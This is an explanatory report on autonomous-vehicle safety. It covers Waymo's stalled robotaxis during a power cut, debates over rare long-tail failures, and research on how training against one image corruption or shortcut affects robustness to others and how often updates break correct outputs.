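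Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them because of dark traffic signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stalled cars also held up at least seven public transport vehicles. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledged it was hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

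The cars could identify a dark signal and had a rule for it, so recognition was not the main problem. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. A small remote staff can normally help a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times, but during the power cut many needed it at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars.

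Even a small excess of requests can cause long waits. If the operators could answer 60 requests a minute and the cars sent 70, then after half an hour 300 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait five minutes. Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that remote workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

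Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. It has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region can cross dark junctions without asking, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check when traffic is especially disorderly. Waymo's answer to the commission doesn't include how often remote workers told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the check provided.

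The change also applies only to power cuts. In July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### Thresholds that depend on speed and risk

Supporters can reply that the false-alarm problem looks worse than it is because the calculation assumes one threshold and one response. A car can respond mildly to weak evidence and save drastic measures for strong evidence. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, a response is worthwhile when

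p × (harm it would prevent) > (1 − p) × (harm it causes if the alarm is false)

With p at 0.19%, the harm prevented has to be more than about 526 times the harm from a false alarm. Easing off the accelerator for a second on an empty road may well meet that condition. An emergency stop in fast traffic probably doesn't, because the car behind might hit the stopping car. For emergency stops, the developer would need a stricter threshold, which raises p but misses more unfamiliar scenes.

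Higher speed affects both sides of the formula. Braking distance quadruples when speed doubles, so a fast car has to act earlier and on weaker evidence. But sudden braking is also more dangerous at high speed. On a motorway, the formula therefore supports early, gentle slowing more clearly than a lower threshold for stopping. In a car park, where stopping does little harm, the car can stop at almost any doubt, unless it would block an ambulance.

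Waymo uses similar reasoning for its blackout regions, since a dark signal is less surprising in an area without power and needs less confirmation. Sinha and colleagues adapt the robot's movements after an alarm, but they don't vary the threshold with speed. To set separate thresholds, a developer has to estimate how often alarms are real in each setting, and the rarest scenes may have only a handful of recorded examples.

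## The view that rare failures cannot be removed one at a time

Retraining can fix a failure only after it has happened or someone has thought of it. Three critics doubt that this will make driverless cars safe enough. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, argues that there are too many kinds of surprises on the road. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, considers neural-network perception brittle, meaning that it works under a narrow set of assumptions and can fail badly outside them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks cope poorly with anything far from their training examples.

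People who hold this view give three separate reasons: there are too many kinds of rare event to encounter them all in advance, each fix teaches the network the specific instance rather than the concept, and each fix may make the network worse at something else.

### Too many kinds of surprise

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compared two imaginary cars that fail equally often. The failure rates used here are 100 times those in the talk. One car has 100 common types of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The other has 100,000 rare types, each occurring once per billion miles. Both cars therefore fail once per 10,000 miles.

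If a type of failure occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it hasn't yet occurred after m miles is exp(−r × m). Suppose engineers repair every type they see, perfectly and without side effects. If there were K types to begin with, the average rate that remains is

remaining failures per mile = K × r × exp(−r × m)

| Miles driven | Common types seen, out of 100 | One failure per, after repairs | Rare types seen, out of 100,000 | One failure per, after repairs |
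|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63 | 27,200 miles | 100 | 10,010 miles |
| 10 million | Almost certainly all | Almost none left | 995 | 10,100 miles |
| 100 million | All | None left | 9,516 | 11,050 miles |
| 1 billion | All | None left | 63,212 | 27,200 miles |

After 10 million miles, the first car has had 100 repairs and is almost free of failures. The second has had nearly 1,000 repairs, which have lowered its failure rate by 1%. Halving the second car's failure rate would take about 690 million miles and 50,000 repairs.

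A real car would have both common and rare types of failure. If each group caused half of the failures, the car would improve to about one failure per 20,000 miles within its first five million miles and then almost stop improving. Koopman called this limit a ceiling in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and warned that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process might never make a car acceptably safe.

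Ordinary things can combine to produce this many types. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car that recognises 200 ordinary things could meet more than 1.3 million combinations of three, though most of them need no special response. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) likewise attributes the long-tail problem to both the rarity of dangerous events and the huge number of ways driving scenes can vary.

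Koopman thinks a developer needs to catch only enough rare cases that people would accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. But he chose the numbers in his calculation for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide. His calculation shows what would follow if most failures came from very rare types, but it isn't evidence that they do.

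### The instance and the concept

Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Training it on pictures of yellow raincoats might correct that error but still leave it just as unreliable with some other unfamiliar outfit, because it would not have learned that the colour of someone's clothes has no bearing on whether they are a person.

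In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus discusses a car's crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman had attributed the crash to a lack of training pictures of such trailers. A developer can add the pictures, but Marcus objects that a car shouldn't need to have seen a trailer at that angle to avoid it. He wants the car to have a general rule, "don't run into big things". He traces the idea to his work in the 1990s, some of it with the psychologist Steven Pinker, on how children learn the past tense. Children have to memorise "sang" and "went", but they can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard before. Marcus argues that neural networks have no good way to learn such rules.

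Such a rule still depends on the perception system reporting a large object, and the Tesla's system did not report one in the 2016 Florida crash. Lidar can detect a solid object without recognising it, but it also produces phantom points, so the car would need exceptions to the rule.

Marcus's argument also covered reasoning in general, where it has held up less well. In the Google researchers' tests described earlier, longer reasoning made a leading model highly reliable on mathematical and rule-following questions. The model did much worse on visual questions, which is closer to what Marcus would have predicted, and self-driving cars depend on vision.

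Cummings makes a similar argument about context. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that the AI in a car cannot "understand" a situation or consider factors it hasn't observed, as a person would. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she described a recent experiment in which her team drove cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. They found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

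Pedestrians are common in driving data, so a shortage of pedestrian examples probably didn't cause the failure. The system may have learned features of real people that the dummy lacked, which would fit the claim that it had not learned the concept. But the result comes from one driver-assistance system and is weak evidence about robotaxis.

Koopman's evidence that repairs fail to generalise comes mainly from Waymo. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he lists problems with school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Waymo introduced a quick fix for each, but more incidents followed. He asks whether end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, although elsewhere he calls this explanation speculation.

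These cases are weaker evidence about retraining than they first appear. One of Waymo's early measures for construction zones was to keep its cars out of the zones on its map, which does not train the network. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also gives two possible reasons why the cars drove in: they failed to recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that recognised every construction zone could still enter one for the second reason.

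### Why side effects matter more for rare failures

Koopman (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that common statistical models assume a constant failure rate per mile, which may not hold when the software or the surroundings change. The change may be for the better, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that people expect a vehicle's learned components to improve with testing experience.

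Even a small risk of side effects can outweigh the benefit of a repair if the original failure is rare enough. Suppose a repair removes a failure that occurs once per billion miles, but has a 1% chance of introducing one that occurs once per million miles and escapes testing. Over a billion miles, the repair prevents one failure and adds an average of 1% × 1,000 = 10. The repair reduces failures on average only if the chance of that side effect is below 0.1%. If the repair instead removed a failure that occurs once per million miles, the same 1% risk would cancel only a hundredth of the benefit. A developer who has already removed the common failures therefore needs much safer repairs than one who is just starting.

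### The reply: many failures share a cause

Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair removes only one type of failure. Suppose instead that the 100,000 rare types fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and that each group has a single cause, such as a network's reliance on the background behind an object. Each group then produces one failure per million miles, so 10 million miles is enough to reveal almost every group. If engineers can find and remove each group's cause, they remove 1,000 types at once, and the car with rare failures becomes as easy to repair as the car with common ones.

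Repairs that generalise only partly would still help. If each repair removed a tenth of the types remaining in its group, ten repairs per group would leave about 35% of the failures, or one per 29,000 miles, compared with one per 10,100 miles for about the same number of repairs.

The gain from a frozen pretrained network in the navdream tests is some evidence that one change can have such wide effects. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* also cites Waymo's finding that motion forecasting improves predictably with more data and computing power. But the average forecasting error can fall steadily while forecasts for the rarest scenes improve little.

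The variety of data may matter as much as the quantity. Rahul Jain, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says in USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* that self-driving developers use data from only one domain and leave out, for example, recordings from pavement robots. He considers it an open question whether combining data from different domains would help.

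Developers also don't have to wait for each failure to happen. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents tools that use generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. Waymo's world model can generate scenes such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge (Ars Technica, 2026). Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations of familiar things, but doesn't think it will be enough.

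The critics' examples show that a driver can handle a situation without having seen it before. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus gives the example of someone with little experience of parades, who can still see a large crowd and decide to stop and wait.

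Both men use these examples to argue that current systems lack common sense, but the examples also mean that a long list of possible surprises doesn't by itself prove that cars can't handle them. A car could handle many of them with a few general abilities, including caution when something looks wrong. For now, Koopman regards remote workers as the substitute for those abilities, provided that the car requests help when it needs it and the worker has enough time and information to respond.

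### Counting new kinds of failure

Tracking how often new types of failure appear as mileage grows would show which of Koopman's two cars a real system resembles. The car with common failures would almost certainly produce no new types in its tenth million miles, while the car with rare failures would produce about 99, nearly as many as in its first million.

A developer can estimate what lies ahead from a log of past failures, with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

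chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all failures seen

After 10 million miles without repairs, each car would have failed about 1,000 times. In the car with common failure types, nearly every type would have occurred several times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the other car, about 990 types would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be 99%. The log has to come from an unrepaired version, because a successful repair prevents the repeats that the formula depends on. Engineers also have to decide what counts as one type.

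The closest public record is the list of Waymo's recalls. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six by June 2026, covering towed vehicles, utility poles, gates and chains, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports two more in November, one for closed freeway lanes, much like the June recall, and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. That makes eight recalls for about seven kinds of failure.

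Two of those kinds of failure led to recalls in 2024, when Waymo recalled 444 vehicles and then 672. Three new kinds led to recalls in 2026, when the November recalls covered more than 4,400 vehicles, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). If mileage grew in line with the fleet and new kinds had kept appearing at the same rate per mile, there would have been roughly 13 to 20 in 2026. This crude count suggests that new kinds are appearing less often per mile, as they would if many failures shared a cause.

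Recalls are a poor sample of failures, though. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks on 4 July 2026, and no recall on the list covers fireworks. A label such as "construction zones" can also cover many separate errors. On the other hand, Waymo has added freeways and new cities, which would bring new kinds of failure even if none were still appearing on the old roads.

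In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman predicts a new batch of problems each time a fleet grows tenfold. If the batches stay about the same size, new types of problem would appear more slowly than in his calculation, where ten times the miles would initially bring roughly ten times as many types. The recalls fit this pattern reasonably well, but seven kinds of problem are too few to establish it.

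A suitable test could give a better count. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes one that estimates a car's crash rate through importance sampling, which presents dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic and then corrects for the difference. The test is also meant to reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Testers could run it on successive versions of the software and track how many new kinds of failure appeared, although only in situations the test can produce.

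### Where the four views disagree

Four points separate the critics from those who favour more training data, independent components or a safe fallback:

- **Whether robustness carries over from one condition to another.** Supporters of large-scale training expect better features to help with many scenes at once, while Marcus expects little improvement far from the training examples.
- **How often an update breaks what already worked.** Elluswamy expects a large network trained on all the data to improve on everything together. Mobileye relies on separate components to limit the damage, and Koopman treats every update as a possible break with past experience.
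- **Whether tests can show that an update has broken nothing.** A developer who relies on frequent retraining needs such tests most, but the rarest failures are the hardest to test for. A fallback reduces this dependence only if it works when the main system fails.
- **Whether fixes last on the road.** Waymo presents recalls as a normal part of refining its system, while Koopman sees the repeated incidents as a sign that its process for checking fixes is unreliable.

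## Does training against one disturbance help with others?

A developer who trains a network on foggy images hopes it will also do better in rain, snow and low sun. Researchers have tested this mostly by training image classifiers against one corruption and measuring their accuracy on others. Depending on the experiment, the training improved accuracy on the other corruptions, left it unchanged or reduced it.

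### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate network on each of several distortions to sort photographs into 16 classes. Each network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On the other distortions, the training sometimes improved the network's performance slightly and sometimes made it worse.

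A network trained on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, did little better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random selection of pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, even though the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise did well on the eight they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one. A network trained on the missing noise scored above 70% on it.

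In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported more hopeful results. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs with Gaussian noise, which changes most pixels a little and a few a lot. They left half of each training batch clean and tuned the strength of the noise. The network improved on corruptions it had not seen in training, including some that were not noise, and outperformed almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs.

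Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the much stronger noise in the 2018 experiments. But they also started from a pretrained network, while Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so noise strength may not be the whole explanation. A developer who adds mild noise to some of the images used to train an already capable network is closer to the 2020 experiment and can expect some improvement on disturbances other than noise.

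### Coarse structure and fine detail

Even mild noise can have a cost. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained it in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image and make up its coarse structure, such as the broad shape of a lorry against the sky. The high-frequency patterns change quickly and make up fine detail, such as lettering and texture. If a corruption turns an image X into C(X), the change it makes is C(X) − X, and

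high-frequency share = (size of the high-frequency part of the change)² / (size of the whole change)²

Noise has a relatively high share because it varies from pixel to pixel, while fog and low contrast have low shares because they change large areas together.

Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore that detail and rely on coarse structure. Fog and low contrast damage the coarse structure. An ordinary network could still use some of the fine detail in a foggy image, but the noise-trained network ignores it.

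Adversarial training, which adds small changes chosen to mislead the network, has a similar effect. In an earlier experiment, it cut accuracy at the worst contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues set out to explain this result and trained their own networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
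|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

*Accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity for each corruption*

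Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by almost six percentage points but lowered accuracy by 18 points in fog and 25 points at low contrast. A developer who checked only the average would have approved the change. Adversarial training lowered these networks' accuracy at low contrast by only five points on average, so the 30-point loss in the earlier experiment does not apply to every network or severity level.

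Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make a network less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues made such noise by matching its average strength at each frequency to that of the fog corruption. Training on it lowered accuracy at every fog level, from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the thickest. They suggest that coarse structure is harder for networks to ignore than fine detail, because natural images consist mostly of coarse structure. The frequency account therefore explains why noise training lowers accuracy in fog, but it doesn't reliably predict which training images would help.

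*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) gives a more recent example of this pattern. Its training schedule, modelled on how human eyesight develops, made a network more robust to most kinds of noise, blur and weather, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast.

A network trained to cope with camera noise at night might get worse at finding a white trailer against a bright sky. These experiments give developers a reason to check for such a loss, but they used classifiers on everyday pictures, so we can't tell from them how large the loss would be in a car.

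### When variety helps

The AutoAugment column in the table comes from training on a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations because the test included those corruptions. The mixture still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation. On larger photographs, it improved accuracy on 11 of 12. Accuracy on clean images also rose in both cases. Since the mixture helped with both noise and fog, the trade-off between them is avoidable.

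They also left out one corruption at a time, trained a network on all the others at the same severity and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. It rose from 82.3% to 90.2% for low contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. Many of these corruptions are similar to others in the set, so a network trained without shot noise is still trained on speckle noise.

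Results seem to depend heavily on how closely the training images resemble the test conditions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) devised a measure of the distance between a set of altered training images and a corruption, and found that accuracy was higher when the two were close. They then tested several recent training methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard test. The methods did significantly worse, because some of their success on ImageNet-C had come from training on images that resembled its corruptions.

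Training on varied disturbances can even make a classifier worse at handling one that the training left out. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clean pictures of traffic signs and tested them in simulated weather. One classifier also trained on pictures altered by AugMix, which combines several random transformations. In the heaviest rain, the AugMix classifier scored 29.7%, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained only on clean pictures. In the heaviest snow, the AugMix classifier scored about 55%, and the clean-trained one scored above 60%.

 

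Training on realistic snow worked much better. The researchers used a generative model to add snow or rain to pictures of signs, and classifiers trained on the snowy pictures scored about 76% in the heaviest snow. For the heaviest rain, the best result, 70.2%, came from training on moderate rather than extreme rain. This fits the finding by Rusak and colleagues that the strength of a disturbance matters as well as its type. The comparison with AugMix is probably unfair, because the researchers left out part of its original training method and used a very small network.

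Training against some disturbances also helps more than training against others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on Gabor filters, a family of wavy patterns, improved robustness to many other disturbances, while training on JPEG compression or wood-grain patterns reduced it. The effect of training also depends on the network's design. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), repainting each training image in a single style made a transformer network more robust to corruptions but did little for a convolutional one.

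Physical similarity between weather conditions gives some idea of whether training on one will help with another. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) measured whether bad weather changes all of an image's colour channels in the same way. The correlation between channels was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but only about 0.5 for night, so training on fog seems more likely to help in snow than in the dark. Training on artificial fog, with no real fog, also improved their system's results on two sets of real foggy photographs.

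### Several shortcuts at once

Fog and noise degrade an image, but a network can also fail on a clear one if it relies on a shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when training removes one shortcut but leaves another. The title refers to an arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

The UrbanCars dataset consists of images made by pasting cars onto backgrounds. The network has to classify each car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. It can usually guess the type from the background, such as an alley or a forest road, or from an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these clues matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%.

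The researchers tried several ways to correct for these shortcuts. The method in the middle three rows of the table sorts the training images into groups by car type and cue, then gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. It needs a label for each cue it corrects.

| Training | Usual mix of images | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
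| Corrected for background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Corrected for object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Corrected for both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Correcting for the background made the network much worse on cars beside an unusual object, and correcting for the object made it worse on unusual backgrounds. The same happened with all four methods that used labels for only one cue. But in all eight experiments, accuracy rose on the hardest images, where both the background and the object were unusual.

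The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains one final layer on ordinary images and another for each type of altered image, such as those with swapped backgrounds. A separate classifier estimates which type a new image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. This removed most of the model's reliance on both shortcuts with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but the developer has to know the kinds of shortcut in advance to create the altered images.

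Large pretrained models have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that many networks associate a watermark with cardboard boxes, because many ImageNet photographs of boxes have one. Some pretrained models relied less on the watermark than ordinary networks did, but more on the background. Others relied less on every shortcut tested, but none was free of them.

### A rule for when one fix causes another failure

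Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when this trade-off occurs in a simplified model. The network adds up evidence from one feature that defines the object and from several cues that usually accompany it. Its answer is correct if the total is above zero:

score = weight of the defining feature + weights of cues that agree − weights of cues that disagree

Training can stop a network from relying on a cue by varying that cue at random, so that it no longer predicts the right answer.

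Suppose a network recognises stop signs by giving a weight of 2 to their shape, which is the defining feature, 6 to their red colour and 3 to their usual position at the roadside. A faded sign in its usual place loses 6 for the missing red, so it scores 2 − 6 + 3 = −1 and the network misses it. The developer then trains the network to ignore colour.

| Stop sign | Before the fix | Ignoring colour | Ignoring colour and position |
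|---|---|---|---|
| Red, in its usual place | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Faded, in its usual place | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Red, held by a crossing guard | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Faded, held by a crossing guard | −7 | −1 | 2 |

The network now detects the faded roadside sign but misses the red sign in the crossing guard's hand, because colour had been making up for that sign's unusual position. In general, removing a cue causes a new error when the cue supported the right answer and the score before the fix was above zero but no greater than the cue's weight. Here the score was 5 and the weight of colour was 6.

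The worst score still improves, from −7 to −1. In this model, removing a cue never lowers the worst score, which matches the UrbanCars results. But removing one can still make the car less safe overall, because crossing guards with red signs may be far more common than faded signs in odd places.

The model classifies every sign correctly once the defining feature outweighs the remaining cues combined, so a developer may not have to remove every cue. If position had a weight of 1 instead of 3, it would be enough for the model to ignore colour.

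In one version of the model, the weights depend on how often each cue matches the right answer in training. If a cue matches in a share q of the images, then

weight = log[q / (1 − q)]

A cue that matches 95% of the time, like those in UrbanCars, has a weight of 2.94. The defining feature would have to match in more than 95% of the training images to outweigh one such cue, and in more than 99.7% to outweigh two.

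### How well the rule holds in real networks

Alavi tested the rule on networks that classified pictures as cats or dogs. He added four artificial cues to the pictures, including a coloured tint and a border, each of which matched the animal 95% of the time. He then trained networks with every possible combination of cues removed. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the direction the rule predicts. When training removed a helpful cue and left a misleading one in place, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

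When there were eight cues, removing four did not make the network more robust to the other four. Its accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the remaining cues were misleading. This is strong evidence against the idea that training a network against a few shortcuts makes it rely less on shortcuts in general.

Removing all the cues did solve the problem. In the test with four cues, removing them all raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 0% to 70.9%. On UrbanCars, a procedure that removed both cues raised accuracy on the hardest group from 20.0% to 94.1%, and the trade-off between background and object disappeared. The cat-and-dog network became more robust, but it reached only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, compared with 99.2% on familiar pictures when it could also use the cues.

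Those UrbanCars results relied on exact edits, made by recombining the pictures' original parts. When a generative model made the edits instead, accuracy on the hardest group reached only 72.0%, partly because many edits failed to change the cue. Edits that alter the object itself are more harmful. In a test on bird photographs, Alavi removed the background cue but let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird. Accuracy on the hardest group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A developer who uses generated scenes to vary the background behind a stop sign therefore has to check that the edits haven't changed the sign.

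The rule also assumes that training varies the cue in every image. When Alavi varied it in only half of the images in a simulation of the simplified model, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, but the network kept some of its reliance on the cue. Retraining that adds a few hundred corrected scenes to a large dataset would probably cause smaller losses and reduce the network's reliance on the cue by less.

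The result may also depend on which part of the network the developer retrains. In the cat-and-dog test, accuracy on the hardest group was 19.0% after retraining only the last layer, compared with 71.3% after retraining the whole network. In the bird test, which used a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer achieved 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from full retraining. Wang and Lu (2026) found in *Inference Dynamics* that a cue's influence spreads through a network's later layers, which may explain such failures. A correction near the end may therefore change the answer without removing the network's dependence on the cue.

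### Using earlier frames

A car has a source of information that none of these classifiers had, because it saw the same road a moment ago. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, used this to protect systems that combine six camera images into a map of the surroundings as seen from above. RESBev takes the internal representation of the previous map and the car's own movement, and predicts what the current representation should be. It then looks for information in the current, possibly damaged images that is consistent with the prediction:

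repaired representation = prediction + α × information retrieved from the current images

The network learns to set α between 0 and 1, so it can rely more on the prediction when the images are poor.

The researchers trained RESBev on fog, excessive brightness, lost camera frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. They tested it on those and on five disturbances not used in training: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third kind of attack. The scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true areas occupied by vehicles, where 100 is a perfect match.

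| System | No disturbance | Five disturbances used in training | Five new disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 47.0 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| SimpleBEV with RESBev | 55.9 | 32.8 | 33.1 |

RESBev helped as much with the new disturbances as with the ones it had trained on, and it did not worsen results on undisturbed scenes. In a separate test of 3D object detection, RESBev raised BEVFormer's score under the new disturbances from 27.9 to 50.8, close to its undisturbed score of 53.3. The vehicle maps recovered less, and SimpleBEV's score remained more than 20 points below its normal level.

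Some of the new disturbances were similar to the old ones. Darkness and excessive brightness both multiply the pixel values by a constant, and a failed camera resembles a lost frame. But RESBev coped equally well with noise, which had no obvious counterpart among the natural disturbances. Much of this breadth probably comes from RESBev learning how a road scene normally changes from one moment to the next, which is the same whether snow or noise affects the next image.

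A disturbance that lasts could also corrupt the predictions, because they rely on earlier frames. The researchers tested this by damaging 50 frames in a row and feeding each repaired result into the next prediction. With a third system, called LSS, the score under each new disturbance fell by only about 2% between the first frame and the last.

This kind of protection suits disturbances that hide or distort a scene the car can otherwise interpret, but it offers much less against a shortcut. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard looks like a stop sign in every frame, so a prediction from the previous frame would confirm the mistake.

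## How often does an update break what already worked?

The experiments on noise and shortcuts deliberately altered the training images, then checked whether accuracy fell on other kinds of image. An update can also break correct answers when nothing in the new training data conflicts with them. If a developer trains the same network twice on the same images and changes only the random starting weights, several per cent of the answers can go from right to wrong.

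### Why a local correction has distant effects

A network uses most of the same weights for every scene, so a change made to fix one scene can affect all the others. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, note that changing even one weight can affect the output for every input, including those very different from the one being repaired. The change may also remove a cue that was compensating for another weakness, as in Alavi's rule for shortcuts.

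Chance also plays a part, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. Yan and colleagues explain that two training runs can produce networks with very different weights that have the same average error but fail on different images. Researchers call this underspecification because the data and the test score don't determine which of these networks the developer gets, and retraining produces another one.

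The rest of the car's software then has to work with the new network. If a detector places pedestrians half a metre too close to the car, and engineers have tuned the planner to allow for it, a more accurate detector would make the car pass people with half a metre less room. In 2015, engineers at Google described this kind of dependence as "changing anything changes everything". In the model-stitching experiment, an unchanged driving policy failed when its perception network was replaced with a retrained one that was almost as accurate. Yan and colleagues say this risk is why companies seldom update networks within larger systems.

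Forgetting is a separate problem. If a developer fine-tunes a network only on new scenes, the loss doesn't penalize changes to its old answers, and accuracy on old scenes tends to fall as training goes on. Keeping old examples in the training set reduces this. A network trained from scratch on all the data has nothing to forget, but it can still get wrong what its predecessor got right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, write that research on forgetting mostly tracks average performance on old tasks, while a negative flip concerns a single input. The average can therefore stay the same while many individual answers change.

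### How many inputs flip

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a perception network on a million recorded frames, and the error rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. Different updates could produce that result.

| | Wrong before | Repaired | Newly broken | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Update B | 20,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Update B has a negative flip rate of 0.6%, meaning that it gets 0.6% of all frames wrong that the previous version got right. These new errors make up 40% of its total errors. They would probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike. At ten frames a second, 6,000 such frames could be 200 episodes of three seconds each.

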